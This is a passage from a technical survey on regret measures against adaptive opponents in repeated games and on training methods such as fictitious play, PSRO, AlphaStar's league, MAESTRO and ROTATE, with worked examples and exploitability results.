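Suppose the learner takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ over $T$ rounds. Its payoff in round $t$ is $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$, which can depend on earlier actions because the opponent may have reacted to them. External regret compares the learner's total payoff with that of the best single action, keeping the opponent's moves as they were:

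$$R(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a) - u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\big].$$

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses its meaning when the opponent adapts. It imagines a learner that plays $a$ while the opponent still reacts to the original actions. Their alternative, policy regret, supposes that the learner had played $a$ from the start and counts the opponent's reaction:

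$$P(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(a, \dots, a) - u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\big].$$

If the learner randomises, both definitions use expected payoffs. Each regret is sublinear if its average per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. The two regrets are equal against an opponent that ignores the learner's past actions.

External regret and policy regret differ against tit-for-tat. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 if only one defects), defecting always earns the learner exactly 1 more in the current round than cooperating. A learner that cooperates in $c$ rounds therefore has an external regret of $c$. But each cooperation also makes the partner cooperate in the next round, which raises the learner's payoff in that round by 3. The policy regret is therefore $2(T - c)$, to within 3 points.

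| Learner, over 100 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 103 | 0 | 197 |
| Alternates, cooperating first | 203 | 50 | 97 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 100 | 0 |

Against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learner with sublinear external regret must defect almost all the time, earning about 1 point a round instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents with short memories, no sequence of actions can have both low external regret and low policy regret. Tit-for-tat is such an opponent, since external regret plus half the policy regret always comes to about $T$, the number of rounds.

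### How long the opponent remembers

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Any learner plays some action $y$ first with a positive probability $p$. In their proof, the opponent gives a reward of 0 in every later round if the learner's first action was $y$, and 1 otherwise. The learner's expected policy regret is then at least $p(T-1)$, while its external regret is zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its rewards.

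One such opponent permanently punishes the learner for a single defection. A learner that opens with cooperation avoids this penalty, but it would fail against an opponent that permanently punishes cooperation, and it can't tell in advance which of the two it is facing.

The result changes if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last $m$ actions. The learner can then divide the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, repeat one action throughout each block, and pass the block's average payoff to an ordinary learning algorithm as if it were a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as it would if the learner had always played that action. If the ordinary algorithm has external regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and $\tau$ is larger than $m$, the policy regret is at most

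$$\tau\, R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce the second term, which covers the rounds distorted by the opponent's memory, but leave the learner fewer chances to learn. For standard algorithms, whose external regret is proportional to $\sqrt{J}$, the best block length grows as $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret as $T^{2/3}$. The learner doesn't need to know $m$.

For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an opponent that remembers one round, the leading term of the bound is about $4.3\,T^{2/3}$. This is a loss of about 0.04 per round over a million rounds, but 0.43 per round over a thousand, which is a very weak guarantee. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues note that Ofer Dekel and others (2014) later showed the $T^{2/3}$ rate to be the best possible when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, even if the opponent reacts only by lowering the payoff when the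 learner switches actions.

The comparison with a single repeated action is also easy to match in some games. Suppose an opponent gives the learner a reward of 1 whenever the learner changes its action and 0 otherwise. Repeating any one action earns nothing, so a learner that earns nothing has no policy regret.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that the conflict between external and policy regret disappears if both players use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves barely changes its next move. Common methods that adjust action probabilities gradually are stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, because one different move reverses its reply. Low policy regret still doesn't ensure a good result, since two stable learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma both end up defecting and earn about 1 a round each.

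### Comparing with policies that also react

A stronger benchmark lets the alternative strategy react to the opponent, as tit-for-tat does. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark to define repeated policy regret. The alternative may depend on the history of play and change over time, and the opponent reacts to the new history that the alternative creates. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have sublinear repeated policy regret, although their external regret is linear.

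When both players react to each other, short memories no longer limit how long the effects of a move last. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting indefinitely, even though each remembers only one round. More generally, players can encode earlier events in their recent actions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that sublinear regret is impossible unless the alternative changes slowly enough over time and both the alternative and the opponent have imperfect recall. Their algorithms mostly use a stricter condition, under which the influence of older events on a player's action probabilities shrinks exponentially.

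This condition rules out strict tit-for-tat, which cooperates with certainty after one history and never after another. How much reaction it allows depends on the algorithm:

- One algorithm assumes access to a solver for a hard, non-convex optimisation problem. The problem is non-convex because the expected payoff multiplies together the players' action probabilities from successive rounds.
- A second considers changing the learner's strategy in only one round at a time. With two players, its guarantee requires a decay parameter of at most 1/8. An opponent's chance of cooperating can then differ by at most about 7 percentage points between any two histories.
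- A third works with the original regret but requires opponents to change their strategies slowly. It allows a tit-for-tat partner that occasionally moves at random. To bring average regret below $\epsilon$, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon^4$.

The first algorithm may be impractical to run, and the second covers opponents that hardly react. The third comes closest to the tit-for-tat problem because it allows opponents to react strongly, as long as the rule they follow is stable.

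*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) covers games with several moves and hidden information. Play consists of $T$ episodes, and the opponent's policy in each is a fixed function of the learner's last $m$ policies. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, judged against the opponent's settled response to that policy. It grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$.

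The faster rate depends on stronger assumptions. In the 2012 setting, payoffs can change arbitrarily between rounds. Here the rules of the game and the opponent's way of reacting never change, and both belong to a family of models that the learner knows. The learner can therefore use what it observes under one policy to help predict how the opponent will react to another. A small change in the learner's apparent behaviour must also produce only a small change in the opponent's response, and the learner's observations must reveal enough about the hidden state.

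The algorithm chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with its data. It plays this policy for $m-1$ episodes while the opponent adjusts, then keeps playing it and collects data until a scheduled end point or until the data contradict the model. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ in general, using an example in which the opponent never reacts and the only difficulty is finding the best policy by trial and error. The guarantee extends to opponents whose memory fades geometrically instead of stopping after $m$ episodes, but slower fading requires a longer adjustment period.

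### Weaker benchmarks that allow faster learning

Sometimes external regret is too demanding. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, consider a learner that can't see its opponent's actions. Earlier work showed that external regret in this setting can grow as fast as the smaller of $\sqrt{2^H K}$ and $K$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. With 20 steps, regret can grow linearly for the first million episodes. Liu, Luo and colleagues instead compare the learner's results with what the learner could guarantee if the opponent were limited, in each state, to the choices the opponent actually used. Regret by this measure grows as $\sqrt{K}$ against a fixed opponent and at most as $K^{2/3}$ against a changing one.

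Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, use a weaker benchmark for two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs the learner doesn't know. Pure-strategy maximin regret measures how far the learner's total falls short of $T v^*$, where

$$v^* = \max_{x}\,\min_{y}\, u(x, y)$$

is the most that a learner could guarantee per round by always playing one action. This number doesn't depend on how the opponent would have reacted, so the bounds hold against any adaptive opponent.

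The algorithm observes only its own payoffs, and its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. If the game has a strict equilibrium in which neither player randomises, the regret grows only as $\log T$. If every equilibrium involves randomising, the regret stays below a constant however long the match lasts, because the value of the game exceeds the benchmark $v^*$ by some gap $\Delta$. Over $T$ rounds, the learner's total payoff falls short of the value by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, while the benchmark total is lower than the value by $\Delta T$, which eventually outgrows the shortfall.

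In the two-type game, always playing B guarantees 20% of games, while the best mix guarantees 27%. If the opponent can choose its type each round, the bound limits the learner's expected shortfall from a 20% win rate to about 111 wins, over any number of rounds. But a learner that wins only 20% of games has no regret by this measure. In rock-paper-scissors, $v^*$ is −1, so even a player who loses every round meets the benchmark. The result is most informative when an equilibrium without randomising exists, because $v^*$ then equals the value of the game. Even then, the $\log T$ bound contains constants that become large when the learner's best action is only slightly better than the others.

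### Committing to an algorithm

Low regret can also make a learner easy to exploit. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) cites a 2018 result that an auctioneer can take a bidder's entire gain if the bidder uses certain low-regret algorithms. The paper studies which algorithm a learner should commit to when the opponent knows the algorithm and plays whatever sequence of actions earns the opponent the most. If the learner commits to tit-for-tat in a long Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a self-interested opponent will cooperate in almost every round.

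The learner knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's, which are those of one of $k$ possible types. It can maximise either its average payoff over the types, weighted by their probabilities, or its payoff against the worst type. The worst-type objective requires the types' payoffs but not their probabilities. It is less pessimistic than the maximin objective because each type pursues its own interest rather than setting out to hurt the learner.

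The best commitment can include actions that look foolish. In this game, adapted from theirs by fixing one small number at 0.1, each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the opponent's:

| Learner's action | Opponent plays R | Opponent plays S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| B | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| C | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

A learner has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Such a learner almost never plays C, because C is always worse for it than B. The opponent then does best to keep playing S, and the learner earns 3. Now suppose the learner offers to alternate between C against R and A against S, and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent breaks the pattern. The opponent earns 2 a round by accepting and 1 otherwise, and the learner earns 5 if the opponent accepts. The learner's external regret is still low, because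 no single action would have earned more than 4.6 against the same moves.

To find such commitments, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues replace each algorithm with a "menu" of the long-run frequencies of action pairs that an opponent could produce against it. Each type of opponent picks the item it prefers. The designer can then search over the chosen items instead of over all possible algorithms. The amount of computation this search needs depends on whether the learner must also have sublinear external regret.

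| Learner's algorithm | Best average over types | Best result against the worst type |
|---|---|---|
| Must have sublinear external regret | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Unrestricted | Near-optimal in polynomial time if the number of types or the size of the game is fixed | Near-optimal, with polynomial time per round |

Polynomial time means the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For unrestricted algorithms, even checking whether a proposed assignment of outcomes to types is achievable is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely. The worst-case algorithm avoids this check. It starts with a high target for its own payoff and offers each type its favorite outcome among those that meet the target. If the opponent's play shows that the learner can't enforce the offer, the learner lowers the target slightly and tries again. Arunachaleswaran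 and colleagues leave open whether a similar method works for the average.

Requiring sublinear external regret makes the computation easier and protects against opponents that aren't on the list or don't optimise. However, it may rule out a better commitment that the learner could make without this requirement.

### The distance to neural-network policies

These theorems mostly concern games small enough to write out as tables. One could apply the 2012 bound to larger games by treating each complete policy as a single action, but the number of policies grows too quickly. A game with only 20 yes-or-no decisions has about a million deterministic policies. Even if the opponent remembers only one game, the leading term of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the players have played about 800 million games.

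Arora's result avoids counting policies one by one, but it still assumes finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a model family that contains the true game and opponent. It also requires exact planning, which is intractable in general even when the learner knows the game. Continuous states and actions remain open problems, as do opponents that change how they react. A neural-network opponent that keeps training may also violate the memory and smoothness assumptions, because its weights can retain the effects of very old games and a small change in the learner can lead it to a quite different strategy.

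Designers often freeze a network before deployment. Regret bounds for a learning algorithm don't carry over to a frozen copy, because the proofs rely on updates that the copy no longer makes. A frozen network that remembers earlier rounds can still reward or punish an opponent, so the commitment results fit it better. But those results assume that the opponent knows the algorithm and optimises perfectly against it, and that the learner can list every type of opponent it might meet.

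## Training procedures that aim at these objectives

The maximin and minimax-regret objectives take a worst case over a set of opponents that is too large to list. Even a four-round match of rock-paper-scissors allows more than $10^{19}$ deterministic policies. Training procedures therefore keep a small pool of opponents and add to it or reweight it as the learner improves. Several of these procedures would solve one of these objectives if every step were exact.

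### Self-play and fictitious play

In naive self-play, each new policy is a best response to the latest one, so in rock-paper-scissors the learner cycles and loses to policies it had already beaten. Even when each best response is exact, the procedure does not optimize a fixed objective. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, if the learner stops at a policy that is a best response to itself, that policy is maximin, but nothing in the procedure steers the learner to such a policy.

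The same forgetting appears in large games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified training run. The agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46% for self-play and 69% to 71% for the three schemes that also used older copies. Self-play still learned quickly, with an Elo rating of 1519, compared with 1143 for an agent that sampled its opponents uniformly from its past versions.

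Fictitious play is based on uniform sampling of past policies. At each step, the learner computes a best response to an equal mix of all policies so far and adds it to the history. In rock-paper-scissors, if the learner starts with rock and changes its throw whenever two replies tie, its first ten policies are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. The replies still cycle, but the history now holds four rocks, three papers and three scissors. The best reply to that mix wins only 0.1 a round on average, compared with 1 for the best reply to any single policy in it.

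In a two-player zero-sum game, fictitious play with exact best responses solves the maximin objective because its average policy approaches an equilibrium. This guarantee applies only to the average policy. The tenth policy in the example always plays paper, so it loses every round to scissors. To use the average policy, a designer has to save the old policies and draw one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mix.

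### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives a weak early policy the same weight as a strong recent one. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game. Each player has a population of policies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game in which both players must choose from their populations, then adds each player's best response from the full game. (An oracle here is any routine that returns a best response.)

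When neither player has a new best response to add, neither can gain by leaving the current equilibrium, so it is an equilibrium of the full game. Double oracle therefore solves the maximin objective in a finite two-player zero-sum game. It often stops before adding every deterministic policy, but in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, it has to add them all.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method of Lanctot and colleagues, extends double oracle to games that are too large for exact computation. The populations contain neural networks, reinforcement learning supplies approximate best responses, and simulated matches fill a table of payoffs between policies. A rule called the meta-solver turns this table into a meta-strategy, which is a probability distribution over each population. Different meta-solvers give different known methods:

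| Where the meta-solver puts the weight | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| On the latest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| On the policy still in training | Independent learning, as in naive self-play |
| Equally on all finished policies | Fictitious play |
| On an equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

The objective that PSRO would solve if each step were exact therefore depends on the meta-solver. With either of the last two meta-solvers, this objective is maximin in two-player zero-sum games.

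The following table gives the row player's payoff in a game with three actions. The game's value is 0, and always playing Z is a maximin policy.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose each population contains only the policy "always X". One iteration of PSRO with an equilibrium meta-solver then goes as follows:

1. The meta-solver puts all the weight on X, since there is nothing else to choose.
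2. Each player trains a new policy against X. Y earns 1 and the other actions earn 0, so both players learn Y.
3. Y joins both populations.
4. Simulated matches fill in the new payoffs, which are 1 for Y against X and 0 for Y against Y.
5. The meta-solver solves the enlarged table. Y does better than X against either policy, so the new meta-strategy is always Y.

### Why exploitability can rise

The iteration has made both players worse by the maximin standard. A player who always chooses X can lose at most 1, but one who always chooses Y can lose 2 to an opponent who chooses Z. The meta-solver computed an equilibrium using only the policies in the populations, and neither population contained Z.

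These payoffs reproduce the numbers in an example from *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds up both players' losses, so its exploitability figure rises from 2 to 4. One more iteration would add Z and bring exploitability to zero. In a ten-action version of the game, exploitability rises at every iteration except the last. This matters because, in large games, designers usually stop PSRO long before it converges.

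Their remedy is to restrict only one player at a time. The learner must mix policies from its population $\Pi_t$, while the opponent may use any policy in the full game:

$$\max_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi_t)}\ \min_{o \in \mathcal{O}}\ u(\sigma, o).$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi_t)$ is the set of all mixtures of those policies, and the solution is the least exploitable of them. In the example, it plays X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third, and it can lose at most 2/3. Since the population only grows, every mixture available now remains available later, so the solution's exploitability cannot rise. McAleer and colleagues call this algorithm anytime double oracle, because a designer can stop it at any iteration without getting a worse policy than before. It also ends at an equilibrium.

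Solving this one-sided game exactly is as impractical as listing all opponents. Anytime PSRO approximates it with two learners that train together. One is an opponent that uses reinforcement learning to exploit the current mixture. The other adjusts the mixture with an online learning rule such as multiplicative weights, which sets

$$\sigma_k \propto e^{\eta S_k},$$

where $S_k$ is the total payoff that policy $k$ has earned so far against the changing opponent and $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. If the opponent is always an exact best response and the mixture comes within $\epsilon$ of the best one available, the players' summed exploitability can rise by at most $2\epsilon$ between iterations.

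This prevents large increases, but progress can still be slow. A best response is usually deterministic, while an equilibrium may need to mix many deterministic policies. For example, in a 50-action version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium plays every action equally often, any method that adds one deterministic policy at a time has to add all 50.

McAleer and colleagues therefore add a randomized policy as well. The ideal addition would be the equilibrium itself, but that is what the algorithm is meant to find, so Self-play PSRO uses a rough substitute. In each iteration, it trains a new policy against the opponent that is exploiting the learner's mixture. The new policy changes as that opponent changes, and the algorithm adds the new policy's average over the iteration to the population, along with the usual best response. Because the algorithm still adds best responses, its goal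 is still the same equilibrium.

In Liar's Dice, a small version of Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors, self-play PSRO reached lower exploitability than the other two methods early in training. Self-play PSRO needs extra computation, and it tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO because its mixture includes a policy that keeps changing. A designer could change methods partway through training, but McAleer and colleagues have no principled rule for when to switch.

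### Generality, cost and newer versions

A policy with low exploitability within PSRO's restricted game can also have gaps in its experience. If it trains only against equilibrium opponents, it may never practise in situations that those opponents avoid. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population a minimum probability of selection. In Leduc poker, spreading 40% of the probability equally over the population gave the lowest exploitability, while spreading 10% did best against fixed, weaker players.

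They also built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once and avoids storing the full payoff table. Laser-tag players did worse when paired with players from other training runs. With ten levels, the parallel version cut this loss from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. Both players in these pairs were trained with the new method, so the test doesn't measure how they would do against a different kind of opponent. Greater generality can also reduce performance with familiar partners. In a path-finding game where independent learners lost almost nothing when they changed partners, the parallel version reduced the original pairs' reward from 109 to 90.

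Several 2026 papers try to make PSRO more efficient or improve its meta-solver. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to simulate matches between policies, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience needed to train best responses. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) includes the meta-solver in its search for algorithms. Standard PSRO uses one meta-solver both to choose training opponents and to produce the mixture for evaluation, but a mixture that leads to informative best responses is not necessarily hard to exploit.

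Regularised self-play trains a single network instead of a population and penalises it for moving too far from a reference policy, which dampens the cycling. With exact updates, the network itself can converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game. Designers then bring this equilibrium closer to one of the original game by weakening the penalty or updating the reference policy. McAleer and colleagues note that DeepNash, which uses this approach, reached expert level at the board game Stratego. Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO-type methods did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods in small games.

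### League training

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, using self-play, a large population, and agents dedicated to finding weaknesses (Vinyals et al.). DeepMind (2019) compared these agents to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

The league chooses many of its matches by prioritised fictitious self-play. If $w_o$ is the learner's chance of beating opponent $o$, the probability of drawing $o$ is

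$$P(o) = \frac{f(w_o)}{\sum_{o'} f(w_{o'})}.$$

The default weighting, $f(w) = (1-w)^k$, favours opponents that the learner loses to, and a larger $k$ strengthens this preference. A second weighting, $f(w) = w(1-w)$, favours evenly matched opponents and helps a learner that would otherwise lose nearly every game. For a learner that beats three opponents in 100%, 50% and 10% of games, the shares are as follows.

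| Weighting | Opponent beaten 100% | Opponent beaten 50% | Opponent beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $(1-w)$ | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| $(1-w)^2$ | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| $w(1-w)$ | 0% | 74% | 26% |

Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation of the maximin objective. Suppose the league in the two-type game contains one opponent of each type, and the learner adjusts its chance of playing A until neither action does better against the current mix. With $k = 1$, it wins 67% of games against type 1 and 12% against type 2. With $k = 10$, it wins 32% and 25%, close to the maximin result of 27% against both. A larger $k$ therefore makes the learner sacrifice more wins against easy opponents to do better against hard ones.

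The league has three kinds of agent:

- Main agents are the ones that the designers want to use. They play 35% of their games as self-play and 50% against all past players, with prioritised sampling. The other 15% are against past main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters train against the current main agents. If an exploiter wins less than 20% of its games, it plays half of them against earlier versions of the main agents until it improves.
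- League exploiters train against all past players and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

When an exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against each of its targets, or reaches its time limit, a frozen copy joins the league. Main exploiters then restart from a network that imitates human players, and league exploiters do so in a quarter of cases. Restarting lets them look for a new weakness instead of refining their attack on the old one.

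If main exploiters were exact best responses, they would supply the worst-case opponent in the full game, and the main agents would train towards the maximin objective. There is no proof that league training converges, but in the simplified training run, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The full league trained twelve agents for 44 days and created almost 900 players.

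### Gradient descent-ascent over partners

Villin and colleagues keep a fixed list of partners and learn how much weight each should get. Their procedure starts with a uniform distribution $\beta$ and a random policy with parameters $\theta$. At each step, it estimates the learner's expected payoff $U$ with every partner, then updates both sides:

$$\beta \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(\beta - \eta_\beta \nabla_\beta U\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta U.$$

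The first update moves weight towards partners with whom the learner scores badly, and $\mathcal{P}$ turns the result back into a valid distribution. The second update improves the learner against the current distribution. The constants $\eta_\beta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are the step sizes. This version targets the maximin objective over the listed partners. For minimax regret, the distribution instead moves towards partners with high regret, but the policy update stays the same because the best-response payoff doesn't depend on the learner.

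The learner and the adversary can keep reacting to each other without settling on a solution. In the two-type game, the learner plays A more often whenever type 1's share is above 3/11, and the adversary lowers that share whenever the learner plays A more than 1/11 of the time. With small steps, the two numbers circle the solution. Villin and colleagues therefore return a randomly chosen pair from the whole run instead of the last one. A convergence result by Thomas Kleine Buening and others covers softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, when the learner controls only one player. When several copies of the policy play at once, Villin and colleagues use an older version for the other copies so that they can be treated as fixed.

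Worst-case weights can also leave the learner with too little experience of some partners. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin procedure concentrated on a partner who always defects. The learner rarely met cooperation and didn't learn how to respond to it, so its largest regret on the training partners was 9.0, compared with 3.8 for the minimax-regret learner. Another policy could have had the same worst-case payoff and done better with the other partners. In a later cooking experiment, Villin and colleagues chose a random partner 5% of the time to keep their payoff estimates up to date for every partner.

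### MAESTRO

An opponent may be dangerous only in some environments. For example, a player who charges straight ahead is hardest to handle in an open arena, while a defensive player may be harder to beat in a maze. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) therefore chooses opponents and environments together for two-player zero-sum games. It illustrates this dependence with a table of the learner's regret for three opponents in four environments.

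| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Environment 3 has the highest average regret of the environments, and opponent C has the highest of the opponents, but the regret against opponent C in environment 3 is only 0.4. The highest regret for any pair is 0.6, against opponent A in environment 1, even though neither has an especially high average.

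MAESTRO's opponents are frozen past copies of the learner. Each has its own list of environments where the learner's estimated regret against it was high. The procedure usually picks the opponent whose list contains the highest regret, but gives each of the $N$ opponents a probability of at least $\lambda/N$. With ten opponents and $\lambda = 0.5$, for instance, the highest-regret opponent gets 55% of the games and each of the others 5%. The learner then either trains in an environment from that opponent's list or plays in a random new one, which is used only to measure regret and update the list.

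The theorem of Samvelyan and colleagues describes an equilibrium between the learner and a teacher who picks pairs of environment and opponent. The learner plays a best response to the teacher's distribution over pairs, and that distribution maximises the learner's expected regret. According to the theorem, the learner then follows an equilibrium policy in a game where only its opponent knows the environment. If both players can see the whole environment, the learner plays an equilibrium policy in every environment that the teacher still uses. The theorem assumes exact regret and a teacher who can choose any opponent policy, but the algorithm estimates regret and can choose opponents only from past copies of the learner.

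The proof also assumes that an opponent maximising the learner's regret minimises the learner's payoff, which isn't always true. Suppose the two-type game is the only environment, the learner plays A with probability 8/11, and the teacher makes 3/11 of opponents type 1. The learner has no better reply, and both types cause equal regret, so the theorem's conditions hold. But an opponent playing to win would always be type 2, which would cut the learner's win rate from 27% to 8%. The learner therefore has a minimax-regret policy but not an equilibrium policy of the underlying game. For the theorem to hold, opponents must also play to win. Samvelyan and colleagues describe their opponents this way, but maximising regret doesn't guarantee it.

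In 2023, Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six combinations of existing methods for choosing environments and opponents. They tested the trained agents on 13 laser-tag levels and 21 racing tracks that people had designed and that these agents had not seen in training. MAESTRO had the highest average return in both games against agents from the other methods. It also beat specialists that had trained on a single test environment for the same number of updates. These opponents were new to MAESTRO, but none had trained specifically to exploit it, so the results are only weak evidence about its worst-case performance.

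### ROTATE's alternating loop

MAESTRO reuses opponents that earlier training happened to produce. ROTATE, the method of Wang and colleagues for cooperative games, trains new teammates to target the learner's current weaknesses. It alternates between two phases:

1. With the learner frozen, train a new teammate that maximises the learner's regret while staying competent, along with a best-response partner for that teammate. Add the teammate to a buffer.
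2. With the teammates frozen, train the learner with partners drawn uniformly from the buffer.

The first phase also needs games that start from situations the learner creates, so that the teammate stays competent in them. If the environment can't restart from an arbitrary state, the learner plays until a random moment and then the best-response partner takes over.

Wang and colleagues sample teammates uniformly because always choosing the worst one could leave training stuck on regret that the learner can't reduce. Training can still focus on the learner's weaknesses, because the generator can produce another version of any teammate that the learner handles badly.

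If each step is solved exactly, the second phase maximises average payoff over the buffer, so any worst-case protection must come from the generator. If the types in the two-type game are treated as teammates, a learner that always plays A makes the generator add type 2, and a learner that always plays B makes it add type 1. The buffer's share of type 1 approaches 3/11, and the learner plays A in about 8/11 of the iterations. Averaged over the run, this is the minimax-regret policy. But ROTATE returns the last learner, which always plays A or always plays B, rather than this average. This would be less of a problem for a learner that can identify its teammate during a game, and Wang and colleagues use learners with memory for that purpose.

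### Where the guarantees fail

The theorems behind these procedures mostly assume that training finds exact best responses. When it doesn't, a procedure can appear to have finished when it hasn't. If training in the three-action game fails to discover Z, PSRO finds no new policy, stops at Y and measures an exploitability of zero, although the true figure is 2. A trained opponent's winnings are therefore only a lower bound on how much the learner can lose.

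Such failures are likely in complicated games. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a StarCraft player who has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first when building air units, so trial and error rarely finds a good air strategy. They used human games to guide the search, and without that data the agent's Elo rating fell from 1540 to 149. The human data also kept the league's opponents close to styles that people play, so the league may have missed effective strategies that nobody uses.

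Even with perfect training, a finite population can limit how robust an agent is. In a four-round match of rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks one deterministic policy before the match needs at least 81 policies to be unexploitable, because every sequence of four throws must be equally likely, while a player who can switch policies before each throw needs only three. Most PSRO variants pick a policy at random at the start of the game and keep it throughout. McAleer and colleagues point out that this can require exponentially more policies than randomizing at each decision, and suggest combining their method with algorithms that do the latter.

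A regret estimate can be too low if the best response is undertrained, or too high if the learner has improved since the estimate was made. MAESTRO freezes its opponents so that changes in them don't invalidate the estimates. The learner keeps changing, however, so MAESTRO also uses the age of each estimate when selecting environments. For ROTATE, Wang and colleagues compared the best responses from training with independently trained ones and found some errors, but no consistent bias.

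Even with accurate estimates, the learner and its adversary may never reach equilibrium. Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when MAESTRO would converge. A stable training score is weak evidence of equilibrium because, in the two-type game, a learner that always plays A scores the same against the hardest mix as the maximin learner does.

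## Exact measurement in small games

In a small enough game, a program can calculate exactly how much a policy would lose to its worst opponent. The learner's policy is fixed, so only the opponent has choices to make, and the program works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information states (everything a player has seen and done up to a decision), it picks the action with the highest expected value, weighting the possible hidden cards or moves by how likely they are under the learner's policy. The result is a best response, meaning that no other opponent can do better against that policy.

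### Policy gradients in five solvable games

Researchers have reported exact exploitability mostly for very small games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games test a different skill from larger ones. A learner encounters each situation in Leduc many times, so it succeeds by getting a few probabilities almost exactly right, whereas in a larger game it must play well in situations it has never seen. For larger games, researchers usually run head-to-head matches instead, but the results can be cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which makes them hard to interpret.

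For a comparison presented at ICLR 2026, Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast exact calculations for five larger games. One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one challenges. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell picks again under the "classical" rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

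| Game | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the first player can always win Dark Hex.

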